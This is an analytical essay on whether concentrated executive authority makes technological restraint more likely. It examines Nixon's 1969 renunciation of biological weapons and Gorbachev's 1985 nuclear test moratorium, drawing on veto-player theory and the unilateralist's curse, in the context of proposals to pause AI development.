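# Top-down executive decisions as a source of technological restraint

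## What is top-down restraint, and what is it said to prove?

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, test, keep or deploy a technology that the decider could have and has some reason to want. Governments have shown it through treaties, statutes and budget cuts, but a few famous cases are credited to one leader. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stockpile. Twenty-six days earlier, officials from across the government had met at the White House to prepare the question for him. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping a full biological capability. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, said yes. Nixon therefore ended a programme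 that his most senior military advisers wanted to keep.

One possible lesson from this is that stopping a dangerous technology takes somebody with the power to stop it over other people's objections. Whether that is true matters now because both sides of the debate over pausing AI development use this kind of history. The essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* counts biological weapons, despite Soviet cheating, among its evidence that existing institutions can halt a technology. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, points to Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control as a reason to expect China to ignore limits on AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to the forum index *AI moratorium*.

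### What the words mean

A delay in technology counts as restraint only if someone decided against the technology, and many delays don't meet that test. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveys technologies that people delayed or abandoned, and two of its examples are the mechanised sawmill and the flying shuttle. Inventors in England left the sawmill alone for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. The flying shuttle, a simple improvement to the loom, arrived in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. Neither is restraint, since nobody who had the technology within reach rejected it. A better example is "death dust", or radiological weapons, which contaminate an area without a nuclear explosion. The American, British and Soviet governments each had the option of such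 weapons and dropped it.

Maas reserves the word "restraint" for holding off indefinitely. This report also includes temporary halts, because some of the best-known halts were meant to be temporary. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt that the decider declares to be temporary or conditional, so lifting it breaks no promise. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared one in July 1985. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) recounts that he stopped Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States stopped testing too. A renunciation is a halt that the decider declares to be permanent, usually destroying whatever already exists. Nixon's 1969 announcement is the standard example.

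"Unilateral" and "top-down" are easily confused. A state or company acts unilaterally when it acts without waiting for its rivals to agree, whether or not one person made the decision. Bidgood and Revill also apply the word to a group of states acting together, but here it means one state or one company. According to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules until new nuclear power plants were unprofitable. The step was unilateral because the rules bound only the United States, but it came from years of agency rule-making rather than a president's order.

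A decision is top-down when the head of a government or company makes it on their own authority over the people below them, whatever advice they received first. Maas's example is the ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan. He says it lasted 250 years, though historians disagree about how complete it was. Nixon's renunciation was both unilateral and, at least on its face, top-down.

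### Authority over whom?

"Concentrated authority" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean internal concentration, where few people inside one government or company need to agree before it acts. It can also mean external concentration, where few independent governments or companies can build the technology, or one body commands all of those that can. A leader may have one without the other.

Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear testing is an unusually clear example of top-down restraint. He took office in March and quickly changed how Moscow made arms control policy. He gave a bigger role to a commission drawn from the party, the ministries, the KGB and the military industries, and replaced experienced foreign policy officials with people closer to his views. Bidgood and Revill conclude that these changes gave him the freedom to try unilateral measures whether or not Washington reciprocated.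 But he had no power over Washington. President Ronald Reagan considered the moratorium largely propaganda and decided that December that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The Soviet halt lasted about 19 months, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time, and the technology kept advancing.

Conversely, external concentration can be high without one person being in control. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, observes that the supply of the most advanced AI chips depends on a small number of companies, including ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips. But one person can't necessarily shut off that supply, because these companies have boards and shareholders and operate under governments with courts and legislatures.

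Carlsmith also distinguishes restraint that one actor can manage alone from restraint that several actors have to coordinate. A developer ahead of its competitors can use its lead for safety work, which he calls "burning a lead". A developer without a lead can still drop out of the race and accept falling behind. In both cases, Carlsmith writes, "a single cautious actor can just do it". The pull towards centralised power comes mostly from coordinated restraint, where everyone has to slow down and someone has to make sure they do. Internal concentration therefore mainly affects whether a given government or company stops, while external concentration mainly affects whether every actor that matters stops.

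An authority over every builder need not build anything itself. Carlsmith compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies the safety of aircraft in the United States without making any, and leaves several manufacturers in competition. He thinks this separation is much harder to maintain between hostile states, where there is no neutral third party to certify safety. So "one body over them all" could mean a regulator with the power to order a halt, or a single project that owns the technology. An argument for the regulator does not automatically support the single project, which is a far more alarming thing to ask for.

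What a historical case shows about unilateral restraint depends on what counts as success. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece against AI limits, asserts that "Unilateral disarmament does not work". If "work" means that rivals follow, the Soviet moratorium supports the assertion. But Bidgood and Revill list other aims governments have for such steps, including lower defence spending, less domestic pressure and a stronger position in later negotiations. A halt can achieve some of these even if no rival follows.

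### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that a pause takes concentrated authority might mean any of these:

- Concentrated authority is necessary: no pause happens without it.
- Concentrated authority is sufficient: where it exists, a pause will follow if the person who holds it wants one.
- Concentrated authority makes a pause more likely than it would be if many people had to agree.

The necessity claim is the boldest, and it is most often made as an objection to pausing. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. This argument depends on the premise that no lesser arrangement would work. One good counterexample would defeat the necessity claim. It would be a technology that somebody could have built and had reason to want, but that was really halted even though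 no single person or body could have imposed the halt.

Defenders of the necessity claim can explain away any counterexample by assuming that whoever halted the technology must have had concentrated authority. If a parliament of several hundred members bans something, they can say that the state's monopoly on lawmaking is concentrated enough. The claim is then true but uninteresting. To be meaningful, it needs a fixed definition of concentrated authority, such as only a few people needing to agree, which a parliamentary majority would not meet.

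The sufficiency claim needs the condition "if the person who holds it wants one". Without it, the claim is plainly false, because powerful leaders often build dangerous things. The Soviet government, which hardly lacked central power, signed a ban on biological weapons and then kept developing them. With the condition included, one clear case of a leader who had the authority and ordered a halt but did not get it would be enough to refute the claim. Gorbachev is already a counterexample for halts meant to cover rivals as well, since he had the internal authority and wanted a joint moratorium but did not get one. Whether internal authority is sufficient for a halt at home is a harder question, and the answer depends on how well subordinates obey.

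A single case, such as a parliament that stops a technology or a dictator who speeds one up, cannot refute the claim about likelihood. Testing the claim requires a comparison of rates, which a collection of famous halts cannot provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten out of a hundred weapons programmes were halted, eight of them by single leaders. If single leaders controlled eighty of the hundred programmes, they stopped one in ten, and so did the committees and parliaments in charge of the other twenty. Single leaders would then be no more likely to stop a programme, even though they ordered most of the halts. A proper test therefore also has to count the programmes that leaders continued or accelerated, which are easy to leave out when restraint is the subject.

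The historical record is also skewed. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that exist, while proposals that nobody built tend to become obscure, so people underestimate how common restraint has been. The same bias probably exaggerates leaders' role in restraint, because historians are more likely to record a president's announcement than a committee quietly letting a budget line lapse.

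### Four tests for a case

How much a story about a leader stopping a technology proves depends on who made the decision, whose objection the leader overrode, whether the halt would probably have happened anyway, and whether it lasted.

The name on an order is a poor guide to who made the decision. Kissinger presented the 1969 renunciation as the president's decision in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which put it into effect, but such memoranda are always written that way. The papers listed in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* begin with a request for a review from Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense. A leader who signs what most of the government has already recommended has still made a top-down decision, but it is weaker evidence of what authority can do than a decision made against most of the government's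 advice.

This is why it matters whose objection the leader overrode. If nobody with influence wanted the technology, a committee could have stopped it as easily. The objector needs to be somebody who would otherwise have kept the programme going, and whose agreement a more collective system would have required. But a lack of objectors may not mean that the leader's authority was unnecessary. Gorbachev had changed the people around him before he announced his moratorium in July 1985, so any lack of objection in Moscow that month may have been a result of his authority.

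It is usually hardest to establish whether the halt would have come anyway. Maas finds that governments have dropped technologies because they looked unworkable, cost too much or duplicated something the government already had, or because of infighting or political upheaval. In a few cases, the motive does seem to have been real concern about risk, treaty commitments or standing abroad. An observer may credit a leader with giving up a weapon that would have been dropped anyway, or may dismiss a real sacrifice by saying that the weapon never had a future. Reagan made a similar argument about the Soviet moratorium in August 1985, when he told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". This is a plausible explanation for the original five months, and some American officials believed that Moscow had rushed through an unusual number of tests beforehand. It becomes less plausible with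 each of the extensions that followed.

A halt can fail to hold because subordinates disobey it or because a leader later reverses it. Disobedience may stay hidden for years. In *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, Wampler (2001) describes how Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's ban. Reversal is easier to see but harder to judge, because the standard depends on what the leader promised. Resuming after three years means a renunciation has failed, but it may be consistent with everything the leader promised in a moratorium, though rivals may judge it more harshly. Nikita Khrushchev, an earlier Soviet leader, began a pause in nuclear testing in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. When Gorbachev announced his own pause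 in 1985, Bidgood and Revill report, many in the Reagan administration still remembered that episode and were determined "never to be taken in again".

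## Why might one leader stop what a committee would continue?

The simplest reason to expect a single leader to stop a programme that a committee would continue is that a committee has more people who can refuse to stop it. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is necessary before a policy can change. George Tsebelis introduced the idea in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare governments of every kind by their capacity to change policy. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players under the constitution. In a typical European coalition government, each party in the coalition is one.

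*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) starts from what each player would accept in place of the status quo. A weapons programme might have a budget of 6, on an invented scale from 0 (no programme) to 10. Each player has a preferred budget and accepts any change that brings the budget closer to it. A player who prefers 2 would accept any cut, including ending the programme. A player who prefers 5 would accept only budgets between 4 and 6. If both must agree, they can trim the programme but not end it. If a third player who prefers 7 must also agree, the budget cannot change, because that player rejects every cut and the other two reject every increase.

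Tsebelis calls the set of changes that every veto player would accept the "winset" of the status quo. Adding players can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, and it also tends to shrink as their preferences move apart. If two players prefer 2 and 5 on a policy scale, a third who prefers 4 would accept every change they both accept, so giving that person a veto obstructs nothing new. Tsebelis calls this absorption. The number of offices can therefore be a poor guide to how hard a policy is to change. Two offices with opposed views can keep a policy frozen, even though five like-minded offices may be no harder to move than one.

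Requiring many people to agree protects the status quo, whether or not that means restraint. If a weapons programme doesn't exist yet, the status quo is 0, and one player who prefers 0 can keep it there however keen the others are. The requirement that makes a programme hard to end therefore also makes it hard to start. Tsebelis makes the same argument about public debt. He expects divided governments to preserve whatever deficits they inherit, high in Italy and low in Switzerland, whereas many economists held that such governments cause deficits. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) adds that institutions that permit change may also allow a desirable status quo to be replaced.

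The outcome when nobody decides also matters. Tsebelis notes that the strictly correct term for this is the "default outcome", which is usually, but not always, the existing policy. If a programme ends unless several bodies renew its funding each year, the default is a halt, and every extra veto player could end the programme.

Tsebelis found evidence for the general pattern in laws on working time and working conditions. Parliamentary democracies with one or few veto players passed significant laws in this area more often than those with many. He also points to the European Union, whose member governments had in practice decided by unanimity until a 1987 agreement introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed within five years. Labour law and market rules are very different from weapons programmes, though. And according to the theory, many veto players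 with distant views are enough to keep a policy in place, but having only one doesn't ensure change. In the example above, a lone decider who preferred a budget of 7 would expand the programme.

### Five offices and a lone decider

Suppose the defence ministry, military chiefs, foreign ministry, intelligence service and budget office must all agree to end a programme, and each agrees independently with probability 0.8. The probability that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, while a lone decider with the same inclination ends the programme with probability 0.8. The same probabilities apply to a proposal to start a programme, so the lone decider is also more likely to approve a new one.

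The gap depends heavily on the five offices judging independently, which they rarely do in practice. Their officials read the same intelligence, attend the same meetings and know what the president wants to hear. Suppose that half the time a shared briefing leads all five to the same view, which favours an end with probability 0.8, and that the other half of the time they judge independently. The probability that all five favour an end is then 0.56, up from 0.33 if they always judged independently. If they always took the same view, it would be 0.8, and the lone decider would have no advantage.

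Sharing information can also change minds. If good evidence raised each office's probability of agreeing to 0.95, all five would agree with probability 0.77, even if their remaining doubts were independent. A lone decider with the same evidence would agree with probability 0.95, so the gap would shrink from 0.47 to 0.18.

The example also compares the leader with the most obstructive kind of committee, one that needs unanimity. If a simple majority of the five offices were enough, they would end the programme with probability 0.94, which is higher than the lone decider's probability. But if each office favours ending the programme with probability only 0.3, a majority does so with probability 0.16, against 0.3 for a lone decider of the same mind. One leader is therefore more likely than a committee to end the programme when the committee needs something close to unanimity, or when most of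 its members want to continue.

Not every office that opposes a halt can veto it. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a biological weapons capability in 1969 and Nixon gave it up anyway, so their formal role on that question was to advise. An adviser makes a halt less likely only if the leader is reluctant to overrule them.

### Easy to stop, easy to restart

The freedom that lets a leader stop a programme also lets the next leader restart it. Suppose each new leader has a 30% chance of reversing the decision to stop. The decision then has a 24% chance of surviving four successions. If two bodies must both agree to reverse it, and each has a 30% chance of agreeing, the chance of reversal at each succession falls to 9%, and the chance of surviving four successions rises to 69%. These figures assume that the two bodies judge independently and that each succession is independent of the last. If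 one party controlled both bodies, the second would add little protection.

The table combines the two examples to give the probability that each arrangement produces a halt that is still in place after four successions, assuming that each person or body agrees to a halt with probability 0.8 and to a reversal with probability 0.3.

| Who must agree to halt | Who must agree to reverse | Halt happens | Halt then survives four successions | Both |
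|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | One leader | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Five offices | The same five | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Two bodies | The same two | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| One leader | Two bodies | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

A lone leader is the most likely to order a halt, but the least effective at restraint when a lone successor can undo the decision. The best arrangement lets one person stop the work but requires several to restart it. A leader can achieve this by locking in the decision through a treaty, a statute or physical destruction, which a successor can't easily reverse. But treaties and statutes usually need the consent of the bodies that the leader avoided by acting alone. Destruction often doesn't need that consent, which may be part of its appeal.

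The figure of 0.3 is invented, and a constant probability is unrealistic. Reversal probably becomes less likely as a programme's staff retire and its buildings are converted to other uses, and more likely if a rival starts a similar programme.

### Moving first

An American president can sometimes change the status quo before the other veto players vote. Moe and Howell (1999) argue in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* that this is the distinctive power of the modern presidency. Once a president issues an order, the change has already been made, and it is up to Congress to respond.

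A president's order to halt a programme is hard to reverse through Congress. Opponents need a bill that gets through subcommittees, committees and floor votes, survives a possible filibuster in the Senate, and passes both houses in identical form. The president has to block it at only one of these points, and can veto it if it gets through them all. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, and by the count that Moe and Howell cite, Congress had overridden only about 7 per cent of vetoes. In Tsebelis's terms, the veto players who could have blocked a bill to end the programme can now block a bill to restore it.

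Moe and Howell also doubt that Congress will defend its authority for its own sake. Each member depends on a district or state for re-election, and although all members benefit from the power of Congress as a whole, hardly any win votes by protecting it. They are therefore most likely to fight an order that hurts their constituents, especially organised and powerful ones. A president could presumably close a few secret laboratories more easily than a programme with factories in forty states.

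Even in Moe and Howell's model, the president can move policy only as far as the legislator whose vote decides whether a veto stands will accept. If the president goes further, that legislator joins the president's opponents. The president's advantage is probably greatest in foreign and military affairs, where Congress tends to delegate broadly because policy may need speed and secrecy. *Power without Persuasion* (Howell, 2003) describes one instrument made for this purpose, the national security directive, which presidents can use to keep a decision from Congress and the public entirely.

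Moving first works as well for starting programmes as for stopping them, although a new programme eventually needs money from Congress. President Kennedy temporarily avoided this need by paying for the Peace Corps from discretionary funds, after Congress had failed three years in a row to create a similar programme.

An order's force also depends on the people who carry it out and the presidents who come later. Howell recounts that when President Clinton threatened to lift the ban on gay people serving in the armed forces, the Joint Chiefs, who were formally his subordinates, fiercely opposed him. A successor can also reverse an order unilaterally. Clinton lifted a ban on funding for international agencies that provide abortion counselling, and George W. Bush reinstated it eight years later.

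### Why a hawk may find it easier

A leader who needs other people's approval has to persuade them, and reputation may matter more for that than formal power. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, try to explain why politicians sometimes carry out policies that their own side has long opposed. Nixon had been a strong anti-communist since the 1950s, yet he opened the way to communist China's international acceptance in the early 1970s. Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin returned all of Sinai to Egypt after opposing land-for-peace deals for ten years.

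In Cukierman and Tommasi's explanation, the leader knows whether circumstances favour a policy and the public doesn't, so the public treats the leader's proposal as evidence. Their 1995 working paper contains a simple version with three possible states of the world. If we apply it to arms policy, circumstances strongly favour restraint with probability *p*, strongly favour more weapons with the same probability, and otherwise favour neither.

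A hawkish leader proposes more weapons when circumstances favour them or are neutral, and proposes restraint only when the case for it is strong enough to overcome the leader's bias towards weapons. A voter who hears a hawk propose restraint can therefore be sure that circumstances favour it. A dove would propose restraint in neutral circumstances too. If circumstances favour restraint with probability *p* and more weapons with the same probability, a voter who hears a dove propose restraint should put the probability that circumstances favour it at *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.2. So the voter accepts restraint from a hawk but rejects the same policy from a dove.

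This works only if the leader's bias is strong enough to decide the neutral cases but weak enough for strong circumstances to outweigh it. *p* must also be below one third, because if good reasons for restraint were common, voters would believe the dove as well. Cukierman and Tommasi therefore expect such reversals to be infrequent. They also acknowledge that large changes don't always need an unlikely sponsor. Margaret Thatcher, for example, privatised British industries in keeping with her convictions.

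The model supports concentrated authority less than its title suggests. A hawk's reputation is useful only when somebody else has to approve the policy, whether in an election, a referendum or negotiations with powerful interest groups, so it wouldn't help a leader who needed nobody's approval. The hawk also doesn't have to be one person, since the election version of the model is about political parties. The model supports only the narrower claim that some leaders may find it easier than others to win approval for the same halt.

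### A wider view than the office's

Offices that run a programme have reasons to continue it that the leader may not share. An army laboratory that loses its mission loses staff and money, while most of the benefits of closing it, such as a better negotiating position or a lower risk of proliferation, go to others. The leader is responsible for both the laboratory's losses and these wider benefits.

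Moe and Howell draw a similar contrast between presidents and legislators. Presidents have a national constituency, are less exposed to special interests and care about their place in history, whereas legislators attend to their districts. Scientists can likewise put their own field first. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) discusses research that gave flu viruses new abilities and carried a small risk of a catastrophic escape. When critics challenged the work, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. They also defended their own area of research, which Armstrong considers a natural reaction in a competitive field.

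This mechanism can give the leader an advantage even over a committee that votes by majority, since a committee made up of offices that would lose something if the programme stopped may lean towards continuing. But it depends on the leader having different interests from those offices, and these may be no better. Moe and Howell describe presidents as wanting history to remember them as strong and effective, and building a new weapon can serve that ambition as well as giving one up. The leader also learns about the programme partly from the people who run it, so a wide view of the national interest is of limited help if the only office that understands the technology is defending it.

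### When anyone can act alone

When several actors can each start something dangerous without permission, too few people have to agree before it happens. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth, which has the most favourable estimate of the benefits, goes ahead, and the result affects all twenty.

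"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" models *N* actors who all want what is best for everybody, any of whom can go ahead with a project alone. Each estimates the project's value as its true value plus an unbiased random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the decision always falls to the most optimistic actor. If the project is harmful and each actor independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead with probability 0.16, and the probability that at least one of four does is about one half.

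The same assumptions give these results for five actors under different rules, first for a harmful project (value −1) and then for a beneficial one (value +1).

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may start it | 0.58 | over 0.99 |
| One named person decides for all | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| A majority decides | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| All five must agree | under 0.01 | 0.42 |

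Giving one person the decision is much safer than letting any member of a group act alone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that the tallest person decides, which removes much of the loss. A majority vote does better still because it follows the middle estimate, while the tallest person's errors and biases go unchecked. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument for a binding collective decision. It supports a single decider mainly when the group can't communicate, can't vote in time or can't trust its members to obey the result.

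Any such authority also has to cover everyone who could act, so even a president with complete control at home doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if scientists defer to their national governments, the problem reappears between nations, because the most optimistic government will permit the work.

Writers disagree about how often the curse matters in practice. Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often manage the problem. Governments share what they know when they negotiate, for example, and drug trials catch bad molecules that an optimistic chemist has passed on. He thinks that the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, citing the original paper's concession that history may not favour conformity.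 Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

Weapons pose a further difficulty because the model assumes that everyone shares a goal and disagrees about the facts, while rival states often agree about the facts and each want to win. A central authority might still restrain those states, but the unilateralist's curse wouldn't be the reason for having one.

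The curse also applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block a project. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good projects fail too often. In the table, requiring all five to agree stops a beneficial project with probability 0.58, the same probability that a harmful one goes ahead when anyone may start it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Armstrong advises people with a veto to raise their estimate of the project's benefits before using that veto. If the project is a proposal to end a dangerous programme, the office that refuses to agree is overusing its veto.

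A power to halt is most open to overuse when many people hold it separately and any one of them can stop everyone. In the model, a single holder would wrongly stop a beneficial project with probability 0.16. A state that leaves an arms race isn't blocking anything in this sense, because its rivals can carry on. A mistaken halt also does less harm when it is easier to undo. Bostrom and colleagues find the unilateralist's curse milder for reversible actions, which makes a lone power to pause easier to defend than a lone power to renounce. A government can resume suspended tests within months, but it may never be able to recall mosquitoes genetically altered to spread their genes through a wild population.

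## Did Nixon alone end the American biological weapons programme?

Nixon did not end the programme alone. Before his decision in November 1969, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had asked for a review of the programme, stopped production and backed renunciation. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed with Laird. Nixon's own part was larger in February 1970, when he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. This went further than the Pentagon and his science adviser wanted, and further than Kissinger's typed recommendation. People usually cite the 1969 decision as restraint by a single leader, but the toxin decision is better evidence of what a president's authority can add.

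### A chemical accident and a defence secretary

The United States began its biological weapons programme in 1942, and by the late 1960s it had a small working arsenal. According to minutes that Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year and said the stockpile came to pounds, not tons.

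The programme's political trouble started in March 1968, when an open-air test of nerve gas at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong and killed thousands of sheep on nearby land. James Ramsden, an Army major, puts the number at more than 6,000 in his thesis, *The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971). Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on these weapons, puts it at 3,000 in *Biological warfare*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. The accident did not involve biological weapons, but critics and officials treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, "CBW". Ramsden describes how anger over the sheep merged with objections to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and to the way the Army stored and transported its agents. Representative Richard McCarthy led the campaign in Congress, and the criticism peaked in the middle of 1969.

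Congress had already limited how the Pentagon could test, transport and dispose of these agents through a law approved on 19 November 1969, six days before Nixon's announcement, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). The status quo was therefore getting harder to maintain before Nixon changed it.

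Laird, a former congressman who headed the department that owned the weapons, made the first move towards renunciation when he asked Kissinger for an immediate review on 30 April 1969. Part of his purpose was to save chemical weapons by separating them from biological ones in the public mind. That summer he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", and in November he explained to the National Security Council that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones too. He thought the country needed chemical weapons to deter a Soviet chemical attack, and he warned that it was close to losing them.

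Kissinger took the request to Nixon, and on 28 May an order known as NSSM 59 set up the study. It went to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, a committee under Ronald Spiers of the State Department. That autumn, the National Security Council staff found that the government had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" for either kind of weapon.

The Pentagon was slow to contribute. According to the State Department's summaries of the records, Laird insisted on seeing his department's papers on the main issues as officials wrote them. Spiers complained to Kissinger about the delay, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. The Pentagon eventually produced two papers that contradicted each other, so it had no agreed case for keeping the weapons.

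Laird halted the production of biological agents on 15 August, before the study was finished. This was a moratorium rather than a renunciation, and it left existing stocks alone. Still, a cabinet secretary had stopped production more than three months before the president renounced the weapons.

Pressure also came from abroad. In July Britain presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would ban biological weapons and leave chemical ones for later. This suited anyone who wanted to give up biological weapons but keep chemical ones. The Soviet Union was proposing to ban both, and Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington still had no position.

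Scientists also pressed for an end to the programme. The President's Science Advisory Committee contributed a report to the review, and other experts wrote to Kissinger directly. One letter, dated 25 August 1969 and now in Harvard's Meselson CBW Archive, described a meeting of specialists in Massachusetts. The specialists judged that biological weapons added nothing to the American nuclear deterrent, whereas chemical weapons might offer a middle course in a land war. They were also very interested in a suggestion by James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States announce a unilateral ban. Nixon announced a very similar ban three months later.

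### Who framed the choice

The Army ran the biological programme, but the Army Staff had no seat on Spiers's committee. David Goldman's *The Generals and the Germs* (Journal of Military History, 2009) uses declassified documents to show that the review excluded the Army. The Joint Chiefs represented the armed services as a whole, and the Army's own experts had no separate representation.

The White House kept the Army Staff, the likeliest objector, out of the review. Including it would probably have made the review slower and more contentious, but might not have changed the result. Goldman argues that the Army's mismanagement of its programmes was a main cause of their end, and that many Army leaders came to support Nixon's decision.

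Kissinger had more influence over how the question reached the president. The committee had divided the subject into eleven issues. According to minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019), Kissinger asked officials at the 30 October meeting to regroup these under three headings: biological weapons, chemical weapons, and the position of tear gas and herbicides under the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using poison gas and germs in war. This helped Laird, because it let the president decide on biological weapons separately.

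Kissinger then wrote a short paper for Nixon, dated 17 November, with four options for biological weapons:

1. Keep a full capability, with both lethal weapons and "incapacitating" ones, which are meant to make people ill without killing them.
2. Keep only the incapacitating weapons.
3. Keep no weapons, but do research for both attack and defence.
4. Do research for defence only, with enough work on offensive methods to avoid being taken by surprise.

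The committee's longer report included arguments for the third option, namely that offensive research would reduce the risk of technological surprise, teach the United States how to protect its troops, and help it respond faster to a new threat. In his paper for Nixon, Kissinger listed the option but left out these arguments. He summarised the arguments for a full capability and for "research and development only", then recommended the fourth option. He also told Nixon that he needed to read only this paper and his talking points, and put the rest of the material in a separate background book. If Nixon followed that advice, he would not have seen the case for offensive research.

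It is hard to say how much this changed. Kissinger did report that the Joint Chiefs disagreed, and Wheeler was able to argue their case in person. But a few people around Nixon chose who took part, how to divide the question and which arguments he would read. This shows that internal concentration can shape a decision well before the leader gives an order. If several bodies had needed to consent, each could have insisted on its own version of the paper.

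Kissinger and Laird had also settled the main point between themselves. On the evening of 17 November, Laird told Kissinger by telephone that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. They spoke again shortly before noon the next day, less than four hours before the Council met. Laird said he didn't consider biological weapons strategic, and Kissinger agreed that the country should keep research for defence.

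### The meeting of 18 November

Nixon opened by calling the subject "difficult and unpleasant" and admitting that the government knew little about it. The prepared briefing of Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, confirmed this in the case of the Soviet Union.

Wheeler argued for keeping the weapons because they were cheap and no one could verify what an enemy had. Without them, he said, the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional attack or a nuclear one. He also pointed out that the plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could start production within 30 days, but would need two or three years to restart if the government closed it. The Joint Chiefs therefore wanted to keep both the stockpile and the option of making more.

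Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, doubted that the weapons could do this job. An attack might take two weeks to show its effects, and a biological reply would take another two. He added that nobody knew how the agents would spread or whether they would start epidemics. Philip Farley of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said his agency would welcome a limit to research.

Wheeler then gave way. He said the Joint Chiefs "don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW" and would like a minimal defensive research programme, which was close to what Kissinger had recommended. Laird called for outright renunciation, and Secretary of State William Rogers observed that there was not really much disagreement. Nixon did not have to overrule anyone in the room on biological weapons. According to Ramsden, Laird later acknowledged to the *New York Times* that he had needed to overcome the military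 chiefs' opposition. Laird therefore did at least some of the overruling credited to Nixon.

According to the minutes, Nixon wanted a positive public statement that would serve as an example of "the right leadership" while protecting national security. He expected the Armed Services Committee to oppose the decision and wanted it briefed beforehand. On 25 November he hosted a breakfast for selected members of Congress and then made the announcement, which also limited American biological research to defence.

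The secret order issued the same day was a little less absolute. Kissinger wrote that the limit did not rule out studying the offensive side of biological agents where defence required it. In January 1970 Vincent McRae of the White House science office read this to permit all research short of engineering development, according to the minutes in Mauroni's collection. Admiral Vannoy, again representing the Joint Chiefs, thought an outsider would need fairly full inspection to tell offensive research from defensive. So Nixon gave up the weapons and the means of mass-producing them, but kept much of the knowledge.

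Nixon's decision met little political resistance. Ramsden reports that 35 of the 43 Republican senators signed a letter praising it, and that no military opposition surfaced in public afterwards. Critics in Congress mainly complained that Nixon had not banned chemical weapons too.

### The toxin decision

Nixon's announcement left unclear whether toxins counted as chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping, or biological weapons, which it had just renounced. Toxins are chemicals, since they don't reproduce, but in 1969 the practical way to make them in quantity was to grow the bacteria that produce them. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a second review.

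The toxins mattered very little militarily. The United States had less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and about 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, all for research. But a factory that made toxins from bacteria could also have made biological weapons. At the review meeting on 29 January 1970, Kissinger asked whether keeping such production would effectively nullify the president's decision. Frank Shakespeare, head of the US Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad, thought continued production would spoil the effect of Nixon's statement.

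The officials disagreed over whether Nixon should keep the right to make toxins by any method, keep only the right to make them by chemical synthesis, or renounce them entirely.

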